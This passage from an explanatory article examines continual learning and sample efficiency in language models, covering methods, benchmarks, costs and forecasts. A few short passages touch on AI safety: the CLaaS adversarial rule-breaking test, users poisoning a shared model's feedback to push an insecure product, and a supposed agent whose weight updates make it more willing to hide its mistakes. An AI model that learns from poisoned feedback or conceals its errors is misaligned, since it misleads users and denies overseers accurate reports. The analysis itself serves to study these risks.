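| Copying answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article supplied | 91% | 100% |

The result for indirect questions suggests that the model had learned facts it could use elsewhere, not just a set of answers. But giving the model the right article worked slightly better, without changing the weights. A real search would sometimes fetch the wrong article, so updating the weights should have the greatest advantage where relevant information is hard to find.

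Shenfeld and colleagues also taught one model three skills in a row: answering chemistry questions, using software tools and medical reasoning. When trained with self-distillation, the model kept its earlier skills as it learned later ones, while a model trained to copy expert answers got worse at each skill once training moved to the next. The experiment tested whether the model retained its skills, not whether the first two made the third easier to learn.

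Self-distillation works better in larger models because they are better at learning from examples. On the chemistry questions, it scored lower than copying in a model with 3 billion weights, but four points higher with 7 billion and seven points higher with 14 billion. It needs about 2.5 times as much computation as copying and takes four times as long. Models trained this way still lose some old abilities. The student models also picked up odd habits, such as starting answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

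This method needs good demonstrations, which is the largest obstacle to using it on the job. An employee who has to write a good answer for every case has already done much of the agent's job. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from flawed demonstrations or ordinary user conversations to future work.

### Weights that change at different speeds

The methods so far mostly keep the standard division between a context that changes with every token and weights that change only in training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes an architecture called Hope, which adds components that update at rates between these two.

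Hope passes information through a chain of blocks that update their own weights while the model processes text. One might update every few hundred tokens and another every few thousand. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have stored, while the slow ones keep it longer. If a fast block loses useful information, it may be able to recover it from a slower one. Another part of Hope learns during training how to modify itself, so its updates don't depend entirely on a rule that people wrote.

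Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights to a version of this design and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models sorted customer requests and encyclopaedia entries into categories that arrived in stages, and did better than models using elastic weight consolidation or ordinary in-context learning. In another test, a model learned two languages that were largely new to it, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost nearly everything it had gained, while a version of Hope with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as in-context learning did when each language was learned separately.

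These successes come from a version that keeps standard attention. The full design replaces attention with a compressed memory, which makes it worse at exact recall. In one test, small models trained from scratch had to find one of several marked items in a text of 16,000 tokens. The full version of Hope succeeded 14.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for a standard transformer and 60.8% for Hope with attention. But at 1.3 billion weights, the full version averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, while the transformer averaged 53.4%. Compression seems to lose details without making the model less capable in general, so an accountant's agent might still need attention or notes to find an invoice number.

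Both the language test and the sorting tasks are much shorter than a job. They show that blocks with different speeds can reduce forgetting over a sequence of lessons, but not that a model could keep improving through months of work.

### Training an agent while it works

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested weight updates in something closer to a working agent. The system, whose name is short for "continual learning as a service", runs behind an ordinary chat interface. It stores the agent's conversations with a score for each, and a second computer trains a LoRA adapter on random samples of these. Whenever the adapter improves, the system loads it into the running agent.

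The agent, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, must follow complicated rules while another model tries to talk it into breaking them. The attacker changes its approach as the agent gets better. A program checks whether the agent followed the rules. The agent goes through 100 scenarios once each, in five groups of 20. After each group, the researchers save a copy of the agent and test it on all five groups.

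One version kept earlier examples in its context without changing its weights. The others trained the adapter with different reinforcement learning methods. The most successful of these, SDPO, is a form of self-distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) explains that the teacher in SDPO sees feedback such as error messages instead of the correct answer, so the method doesn't need expert demonstrations.

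| Method | Success on groups not yet trained on | Later loss on earlier groups | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| In-context learning | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The left-hand column is the best evidence of learning, because the final scores include scenarios that the agent trained on. On unseen scenarios, scores rose from about 27% to 61% after at most 80 conversations, which is a large increase. The averages come from nine trials.

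Fallah and colleagues conclude that weight updates work better than in-context learning, but the in-context learning in their comparison was weak. It performed worse than the agent that learned nothing, although the same approach produced clear gains on *Continual Learning Bench*. The experiment also didn't include a good system of notes, which might have done much better. The scenarios were all of one kind, so "later loss" measures whether the agent forgot how to resist earlier attacks, not whether it became worse at arithmetic or writing.

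With REINFORCE++, performance improved as the system kept conversations for replay longer, up to 25 updates, but collapsed when it kept them for 50. Old conversations record what an earlier version of the agent did, so they become less useful as the agent changes. SDPO could still learn from conversations kept for 50 updates.

Companies can retrain products in a similar loop. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, said it released new versions of its autocomplete model several times a day, trained on whether programmers had accepted the suggestions. Autocomplete suits this approach because the suggestions are short and programmers accept or reject them immediately. The approach is harder to apply to an agent that prepares a company's accounts, because its mistakes might not be discovered for a year.

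### Was forgetting the wrong problem?

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers spent too long on forgetting. They mostly studied small networks, but larger ones have more room to keep skills apart, and broad pre-training also reduces forgetting. Forgetting often does less damage than the scores suggest, because a network's early layers can keep much of what they learned about an old task, and retraining only the output layers may be enough to restore performance on that task.

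On this view, the harder problem is to learn things that will help with later learning. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, but they learn new fields much less efficiently than that experience should allow.

The evidence on whether larger models forget more is mixed. Fallah and colleagues cite a study by Luo and colleagues that found that larger language models forget more. This may be because larger models start with higher scores and so have more to lose. Transformer also maintains that forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the first toy networks. The weight-update experiments described here can't settle the question for flagship models, because the largest model tested has 14 billion weights.

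Who does the training explains much of the disagreement. A laboratory can mix data from many subjects, train for weeks and check the result before releasing it. Forgetting is manageable under those conditions, as the success of multi-stage training shows. An agent that learns from one office's corrections has little data, all on one subject, and forgetting remains a serious problem. Solving it would only stop the agent from getting worse; to become better prepared for new work, the agent would also have to recognise which part of a correction applies to other tasks.

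*What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that a model could work out what follows from a new fact and train on its own conclusions, or practice tasks it might face in future. Neither is practical for everything a model reads, so it would still have to select the material worth the effort. The article also cautions that continual learning may not be necessary for any particular goal. For example, a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a model, but the model can still make discoveries in it.

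### One model for everyone, or one each

If a model learns from individual users, its operator has to decide who gets the new weights. Storing a separate copy for each user is expensive. At two bytes per weight, a copy of the half-billion-weight model that Gupta and colleagues used is about a gigabyte, so a million users would need about 1,000 terabytes. Flagship models are far larger. Separate weights also slow down the servers, which normally load one set of weights and use it for many people's requests at once.

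Adapters make this much easier because all users can share the original weights. The LoRA adapter in the same study has 9 million weights, or about 18 megabytes, which comes to 18 terabytes for a million users. The operator would still have to train and update a million adapters, and retrain them whenever it replaced the underlying model, whereas written notes can move to a new model unchanged.

With a shared model, customers benefit from each other's experience, but one customer's information can end up in another's answers. If a law firm asks for a document to be removed, the operator can delete a note about it in seconds. Once the document has influenced the weights, the only sure way to remove it is to go back to an earlier version and repeat the later training without it. Replay makes removal harder because the operator may have kept the document for rehearsal.

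A shared model also gives dishonest users a way to influence the answers everyone else gets. A software supplier could create 20 accounts and approve every answer that recommends its insecure product. Those accounts would be a tiny fraction of all users, but they could supply most of the feedback on that kind of software. In the *CLaaS* experiment, the attacker could only talk to the agent, while a separate program decided which conversations counted as successes. If the attacker had also controlled the scores, the same training loop would have trained the agent to break its rules.

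### When the tested model no longer exists

Ou and Burnham worry that a model could acquire dangerous abilities after testing. This concern applies to any change in the weights, because each change makes the earlier test results a little less informative. If a thorough evaluation takes three weeks and the model changes every day, the tested version is 21 versions behind the current one when the evaluation ends.

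Notes can change an agent's behaviour too, so fixed weights don't guarantee that old tests still apply. But people can read and delete notes, whereas they can't tell from a list of changed weights that the agent has become more willing to hide its mistakes.

An operator could run a set of quick tests after each update and return to the previous version if the results got worse. Reverting is simple with an adapter, since removing it restores the original model exactly. But tests detect only the damage they are designed to measure. In one version of the sparse memory method that Gupta and colleagues tried, accuracy on trivia fell from 25.6% to 22.3% after training while perplexity stayed at 13.1, so checking perplexity alone would have missed the loss.

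## How much experience models need compared with people

An agent that learns from one office's corrections may get only a few dozen a month. Whether that is enough depends on its sample efficiency, meaning how much skill it gains from a given amount of experience. Chollet also bases his definition of intelligence on sample efficiency. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel writes that models are "1/1-millionth as sample efficient as humans during training".

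### Checking the millionfold gap

Patel gets this number by counting words. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would see 50,000 times as many as a person, and it would take 200 trillion to reach a million times as many, so his figure is near the top of his own range.

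Language models also train on far more words than children hear. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, which makes 24 to 84 million by age 12. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists recent open models that trained on about 15 to 40 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 11 to 30 trillion words, or between 130,000 and 1.25 million times as many as a child hears by age 12.

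But the millionfold difference in data overstates the difference in efficiency, because the model also learns things that no 12-year-old knows, such as tax law and dozens of programming languages. A fairer test is to give a model as much language as a child gets and see what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning models in the first round outperformed some models trained on trillions of words.

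*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) found that models trained on about as much language as a child hears still generally do worse than people on tests of syntax. The usual test is also lenient, because it only checks whether the model gives the correct sentence in a pair, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", a higher probability. People can judge a sentence without seeing the alternative. Many of the models are also trained on the same text several times. Ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once.

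Even so, a network can learn much of English grammar from roughly the amount of language a child hears, so the millionfold figure greatly exaggerates the gap for grammar. These tests don't show whether a model with so little data could also reason like a 12-year-old.

### What counts as experience

The size of the gap, and even its direction, depends on what one counts:

| What is compared | Person | Machine | Who gets or needs more |
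|---|---|---|---|
| Words by age 12 and words in training text | 24–84 million | 11–30 trillion | Machine, by 130,000 to 1.25 million times |
| Information from the eyes by age 12 and information in training text | 2,400 trillion bits | 160 trillion bits | Person, by 15 times |
| A 16-year-old's whole waking life and a car fleet's driving | 93,000 hours | 330 million hours | Machine, by about 3,600 times |
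| Moves needed in an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game | Human baseline | About half the baseline (GPT-6 Astra) | Person, by about 2 times |

The estimate for vision comes from *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which assumes that each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, that the second eye adds only 20% because both see nearly the same scene, and that a child has been awake for 200 million seconds by age 12. For the text, it assumes 40 trillion tokens with about 4 bits each.

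Patel objects that people born blind miss nearly all this visual information and are just as intelligent. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same point about people who are both deaf and blind. This is a strong argument against explaining human learning by the volume of sensory data. It doesn't rule out that some sensory experience is essential, since blind children still touch things, move around and find out how their actions affect other people.

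Driving is a harder case for defenders of current methods. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, though Tesla won't have trained on all of them. The essay attributes much of the difference to hardware. The computer in a Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights, and a network that small needs more data to compensate. Byrnes replies that no known algorithm could learn to drive like a person from 18 years of general experience followed by 30 hours of driving lessons. The essay's author thinks there is a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive from about two years of varied driving.

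Evolution may have given people a head start, but the human genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each come to 750 megabytes, while a flagship model takes up terabytes. Useful assumptions and drives, such as curiosity, need far less space. Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people rely on such assumptions. When they disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects in a simple video game, the time players needed to finish it rose from under two minutes to more than 20. The experiment can't separate innate assumptions from learned ones.

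The brain is also bigger than any current model, with 100 to 150 trillion synapses compared with perhaps 5 to 10 trillion weights. Larger networks learn more from each example, but a standard formula for pre-training suggests that size alone would not close the gap. The formula gives a model's prediction error as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that remains however large both are, and the other letters are constants. The exponents α and β are both roughly one third. In that case, a developer who makes the best use of a fixed computing budget ends up with the last two terms equal. An infinitely large model would reduce the middle term to zero, so the last term could double without increasing the error. Because that term is inversely proportional to the cube root of D, the model would need only 1/2³ = 1/8 as much data.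 Patel arrives at a factor of about ten, and concludes that human learning must follow a different curve.

The formula only describes the usual way of training. Developers have had little reason to economise on text while more was easy to get, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes several ways to get more out of the same text. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much new text. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents based on existing ones, and gained up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text. These methods are useful, but they reduce the amount of text needed by far less than a factor of thousands.

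One could also compare an educated adult with a pre-trained model when both start on a new skill. Patel thinks the model still does much worse. For each skill, such as formatting Word documents, developers hire at least hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student may do a textbook exercise once or twice. His evidence is mostly job advertisements and the size of the industry that supplies such data, which show that developers use a lot of examples but not how many they need.

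### One bit per attempt

In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token, because the text shows what actually came next. In RLVR, it may write thousands of tokens and then receive only a pass or a fail. If it passes with probability p, the result carries an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, when p is one half. A model that already passes 99% of the time gets only 0.08 bits per attempt, because the result is seldom a surprise. This makes it slow to turn a fairly reliable agent into a very reliable one.

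In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information models get from pre-training and from reinforcement learning on long tasks. He estimates that pre-training supplies about 3 bits per token. Over 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of an attempt at a hard maths problem, that comes to 30,000 bits, while a pass or fail result supplies at most one. An attempt at a task that takes a person an hour and a half might run to a million tokens, which would make the ratio 3 million to one.

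Ord warns that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a program works is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Developers can also provide more feedback, for instance by giving partial credit or, as in the self-distillation method SDPO, by showing error messages to the teacher.

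Another remedy is a value function, which estimates during an attempt how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, without waiting for the end of the game. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview (*Ilya Sutskever*) that he expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient. Patel pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had found it hard to judge unfinished reasoning this way, since a wrong idea halfway through can still lead to the right answer.

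### What more reinforcement learning would cost

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord used OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, to estimate how much more computing another large improvement from reinforcement learning would take. Using 100 times as much computing to answer each question raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much computing, the square of the 100-fold increase needed when answering questions.

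Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as the last. Earlier research suggests that getting a similar improvement by using more computing per answer would take about 1,000 times as much. Ord squares that figure to estimate that one such step through reinforcement learning alone would take a millionfold increase in computing.

Ord believes developers had already managed an increase of about that size, but they started from so little that it no more than doubled the total cost of training. Another such increase would add far more to the total once reinforcement learning used as much computing as pre-training, as it apparently did for xAI's Grok 4. xAI trained that model on 200,000 chips. Using a million times more computing would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips each, and would take five years' worth of the world's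 electricity.

The estimate depends on the slopes of a few charts, mostly from one company and one type of test. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin and counters that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Ord's calculation also assumes that training methods stay the same. Low information per attempt doesn't support the estimate by itself, because a constant handicap would increase the training needed for every improvement without making each one harder than the last.

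Models have improved a great deal since Ord wrote. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and the industry analyst Dylan Patel attributed major gains to more computing for reinforcement learning. These gains are consistent with Ord's view, since he expected another jump or two from using 10 to 100 times as much computing. Outsiders can't easily test his estimate because companies seldom disclose how much computing recent models used for reinforcement learning.

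### A bet on general problem-solving

The leading laboratories are betting that poor sample efficiency in training won't matter much in the end. Under the plan described in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, developers train a model on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments. The model should pick up general skills, such as working through ambiguity and recovering from mistakes over weeks of work. It could then learn any new job from the information in its context window, with no further training.

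Suppose a model practises with 5,000 accounting programs, each with different menus and error messages. Remembering one program's menus won't help with the next, so training should reward habits that work across programs, such as reading the documentation, trying a small entry first and checking the result. Those habits should still work when an employer gives the model a program it has never used.

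Ord doubts that skills will carry over very far. Training a DeepMind system on one Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* points out that DeepMind's MuZero can play 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th. But these systems started with no general knowledge, while a language model can draw on what it learned in pre-training. Astra's efficient play in ARC games it had never seen shows that some skills carry over, at least between games with clear rules.

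The laboratories' spending is weak evidence that they, too, doubt models will learn on the job. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) asks why companies would train models to make PowerPoint slides if they expected the models to learn such things at work. One answer is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than teaching it separately in every office.

### Work that nobody can replay

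Patel's main objection to the bet is that a task must be repeatable as well as checkable. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and ask each to add the same feature. Because everything else is the same, the differences between their results show which approaches worked.

Patel uses this to explain why models were slower to learn to use websites and desktop applications than to write code. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop, but the shop would soon block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers can build copies of such sites for agents to practise on, but this has taken a lot of human labour. He mentions other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data and the amount of context that video takes up.

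No such copy exists for business or politics. Patel asks how anyone would train an AI to match Lyndon Johnson's skill in Texas politics in 1948, or to build a rocket company in 2002 with $100 million. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed.

Suppose a pricing strategy raises a new company's chance of surviving its first six months from 50% to 55%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference takes roughly 1,600 attempts with the strategy and 1,600 without it. An agent could make 3,200 attempts at a short programming task overnight, but 3,200 six-month trials with companies would take 1,600 years of trading in total, and the market would change in the meantime.

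A person couldn't run 3,200 companies either, but founders learn from a handful of attempts because they can see why a customer left or a supplier refused credit, as well as whether the company survived. Patel considers better sample efficiency necessary for such work because an agent that had it could do the same.

The most promising reply is that models could build the missing simulators. Patel expects rapid progress in computer use once models can write faithful copies of common applications, and says that writing them would also give the models good practice at programming. The port of Bun suggests that models can already rebuild large programs when good tests exist. But OpenAI's agents usually couldn't build training environments without help, so people still have to do much of this work.

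A system can also learn a simulator from recordings. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes Dreamer 4, which learned to predict what happens in the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised in this simulator and learned to obtain diamonds, a long and difficult task, without playing the real game during training. It did better than earlier methods that used 100 times as much data.

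Another system, EfficientZero V2, beat the human baseline on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. In Private Eye, which involves long searches with few rewards, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people. Byrnes objects that simulated practice should also count when comparing such systems with people. That is reasonable when asking how the brain learns so quickly, but the number of real attempts matters more when real experience is scarce and computing power is plentiful.

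Minecraft's rules don't change, and 2,500 hours of play show most of them. But a simulator of Texas voters would have to predict how they would react to a speech nobody has given. Where its predictions were wrong, the agent would learn to win over the simulated voters instead of real ones. Simulators can therefore make up for poor sample efficiency where people already have good data or know the rules, but they help much less with new and rare situations.

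### Do people simply learn better?

Sutskever thinks the underlying problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In his interview with Patel, he compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first. Developers may make this worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to pass.

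He accepts that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, which their ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years. It can't easily explain why people are good at mathematics and programming, which are too recent. Since people learn these quickly and reliably too, he concludes that they probably have a better way of learning in general. He adds that neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which would make it harder for machines to match people.

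The argument has a gap, because mathematics and programming may use much older abilities, such as language, spatial reasoning and planning. Sutskever also supports his claim with everyday observations, such as a model that brings back one bug when it fixes another, rather than a controlled comparison. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Astra could work out new games in fewer moves than people, but agents that learned from simulated bank customers showed little sign of applying those lessons to different requests.

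If people do generalise better than models, letting models learn continually would not be enough, because a system that needs thousands of examples to learn anything will always lag behind a changing world, even if it updates after every experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* summarises the view of Yarrow Bouchard, who thinks AGI is far away because nobody knows how to close the gap in sample efficiency.

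A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in less than a year of play. By the essay's estimate, DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 18 years' worth of recorded human games and then 13,300 years of playing against itself. Suppose a person needs ten games to learn how to beat a new tactic, and AlphaStar needs 13,000 times as many. At ten minutes a game, AlphaStar would need about two and a half years of nonstop play against that tactic, and by then its opponents would be using a different one.

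That calculation assumes that a trained system adapts as slowly as it first learned, but language models sometimes adapt faster. A model that needed trillions of tokens to learn to read can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example. Bouchard's conclusion is therefore convincing for skills that models can only acquire through further training, but much less so for skills they can learn in context.

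### When slow training is good enough

Developers can also accept inefficient training because they only have to do it once. A person who had to read every public program before becoming a competent programmer would never start work, but a company can train one model this way and run millions of copies. Suppose it costs $5 million to teach a model to fill in a customs form. If the copies fill in 10 million forms, the training adds 50 cents to each. If only one firm uses the form, and needs 200 a year, the training costs $25,000 per form in the first year.

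*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that AI could automate many jobs even if it always needed 100 times as much data as people. That is plausible for work that is much the same everywhere. Ord adds that sharing the cost among customers doesn't help with long reasoning, because they have to pay for it every time they use the model.

How quickly a model learns after training is what matters for the firm with the unusual form. *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts Patel's number but argues that it measures "the wrong loop", because pre-training is only preparation for later learning. Progress on Earthborne Rangers between July and October is the main evidence that this later learning is improving. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single game.

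## What the gap means for forecasts

Forecasters who agree that AI systems learn poorly from experience still disagree about what this means for AI progress. Some think developers must solve this problem before they can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, and that solving it will take many years. Others expect a solution soon, or think AI can transform research and the economy without one. Still others suspect that the necessary methods already exist, so the gap could close with little warning.

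### The case for a long wait

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for expecting a delay. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten, and they didn't improve with experience. A model could pick up his style within a session after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but it lost the style by the next session. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written advice to the next. No student would learn to play this way, however good the advice became.

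Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models could do many subtasks but couldn't get to know a firm as its employees do. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

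*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a dinner conversation in which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that one could easily train a network to do that. Patel replies that no laboratory wants to build a training pipeline for the way it prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. People are valuable because they learn such things from a few remarks, and he thinks most jobs require a hundred such judgements a day.

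The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the June essay but thought the difference was one of degree. He suggested in his reply that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but both abilities are improving. He also thought that something other than learning was holding models back on most useful tasks. The evidence on research agents supports this last point, since the agents wrote the code without help but misjudged what their experiments showed.

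### Why it might close soon

In August 2025, Dario Amodei played down the difficulty of continual learning. He said that Anthropic had some evidence for his view, but he didn't publish it. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, quote him on two possible methods: training a model specifically to learn from its context, or updating its weights while it works. His colleague Sholto Douglas went further, predicting that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to *Transformer*.

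Khoja and Hiscott divide advances in AI into routine engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts such as the transformer. They think continual learning needs only a standard breakthrough. Patel points out that even a standard breakthrough can take a while. Two years passed between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the idea behind the reasoning model looks simple in hindsight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that most of that time went into having the idea and committing to it, and that building the model took about four months once people knew the idea worked.

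The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects a solution soon for a different reason. Replying to Patel's June essay, he gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expects AI that codes better than any person to speed up research so much that ideas otherwise due in 2032 will arrive within the same year. The first version might be crude, with developers training the model on its work experience weekly and later daily.

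Patel finds this implausible because he doubts that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover what people have failed to discover in most of a century. But a system doesn't need to have an ability in order to find out how to build it, just as engineers who can't fly can build aeroplanes. GPT-6 Astra solved open mathematical problems even though its weights were fixed. Poor research judgement is a more serious obstacle to Kokotajlo's scenario, because agents that can't tell whether an experiment answered its question will struggle to invent a new way of learning.

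### Was it solved in 2026?

Douglas didn't define "satisfying", so whether he was right depends on how one reads the word. If he only meant that leading models would improve measurably with practice, he was right. Epoch AI found no such improvement on Earthborne Rangers in July, but by October several models were improving with practice, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 gained the most.

An employer would also expect an agent to apply what it learned from one customer to a different request from another. The evidence that agents can do this is weak. Agents serving simulated bank customers improved mainly on requests they had seen before, and the best system on *Continual Learning Bench* achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Neither test included Astra or the Claude Fable models, which may do better.

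Almost everyone would be satisfied with an agent that knew a firm after six months as well as a good employee does, but none of these results comes close to showing one. In October, the *Continual Learning Exam* still placed Claude Cowork and Codex in the lowest of its five tiers. As of December 2026, Douglas was right about the direction but too optimistic about the pace. Laboratories may have better unreleased methods, but outsiders could not confirm that those methods solve the problem.

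### Doing without it

Mowshowitz accepts that continual learning remains unsolved but denies that AI needs it to transform the economy. He argues that firms would reorganise work around what models do well instead of waiting for a model that can fill a job designed for a person. He also thinks Patel could get more out of existing models. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel can save many such examples and supply them at the start of every session. If a coding agent keeps undoing an optimisation because its summary left out the reason for it, someone can explain the optimisation in a code comment.

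Firms also spend far more on training people than on training AI. Mowshowitz asked Claude Opus for an estimate, and he finds its answer of one hour of learning for every two hours of work reasonable. American doctors spend years in college, medical school and residency before they practise on their own. A company that put a fraction of that effort into examples, tools and training for a single AI job might get much better results than Patel got in a hundred hours. Mowshowitz argues that tax work consists mostly of short, common steps that someone can check, such as finding a receipt or filling in a field. He is inclined to bet that both of Patel's milestones will arrive by the end of the years Patel named.

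The two may disagree less than it seems. If a fifth of white-collar employment disappeared, Patel's estimate would be correct, and most people would still call the change transformative. They disagree about the other four-fifths. Preparing examples is worth the effort for a task that comes up every day, but not for a judgement that someone makes twice a year. Nobody has measured how much office work consists of such infrequent judgements.

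Some evidence already supports Mowshowitz's view as it applies to research. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, even though people remained in control and the models did not learn on the job as people do.

### Do the methods already exist?

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that the gap could close quickly because models lack only one connection, a way to move information from the context window into the weights. The weights already hold more facts than a person could learn in several lifetimes, and the context window can hold a whole book. If a developer added the missing connection to a model that was already strong in most other ways, the model could suddenly become much more useful. The essay calls this an overhang because the other abilities are already there.

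It bases its case on two designs from Google researchers, Hope and the earlier Titans. Titans adds a small memory network to a language model. As the model reads, the software checks how well this network can recall the information associated with each new input. The worse the recall, the more the software adjusts the network's weights, while older memories gradually fade. Unlike a KV cache, the memory network doesn't grow as the model reads more.

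Both designs are a long way from a commercial product. The largest published Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens, while recent open models have used 150 to 400 times as many tokens. Separate weights for each user are expensive to serve, so the essay's forecast is that developers will start with updates that many users can share, or with companies that pay for their own version. A company that spends $200,000 a year on a senior engineer might find its own version worth paying for.

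A commenter on the essay sees training data as the main obstacle, because even a suitable design has to learn how to learn, and books and PDFs seldom show anyone failing, getting feedback and doing better next time. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the work behind Hope was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model forget a little less. Ali Behrouz, the work's lead author, also doubted that it was enough.

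A sudden change is still possible. Mowshowitz quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who has long timelines but thinks this is the kind of limitation that lasts until someone finds a "magic trick". Reinforcement learning on written reasoning was such a trick. It shows that one idea can remove a limitation quickly, but not that Titans or Hope is the right idea.

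### Why Patel expects gradual progress

Patel predicted in a December essay that continual learning will develop gradually, as in-context learning did. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could learn from examples in its prompt, and developers are still improving that ability. Patel expected laboratories to release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and thought that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He doubted that the first company to make progress would gain a runaway lead, because competition encourages companies to release advances early and rivals can soon work out how they were done.

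He also expects diminishing returns from experience. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their clients, but the millionth would rarely see anything the others had missed. If the number of useful lessons grows with the square root of the number of copies, a thousandfold increase, from a thousand copies to a million, would produce only about 32 times as many lessons.

The effects could still be enormous, because copies can share what they learn. Patel suggested in June that one system might in effect learn every job in the economy. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that training runs would soon use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. If a machine could learn as much as a person from the same data and computation, developers would already have enough computing power for vastly superhuman AI. But he warns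 that learning from little data may take much more computation per example.

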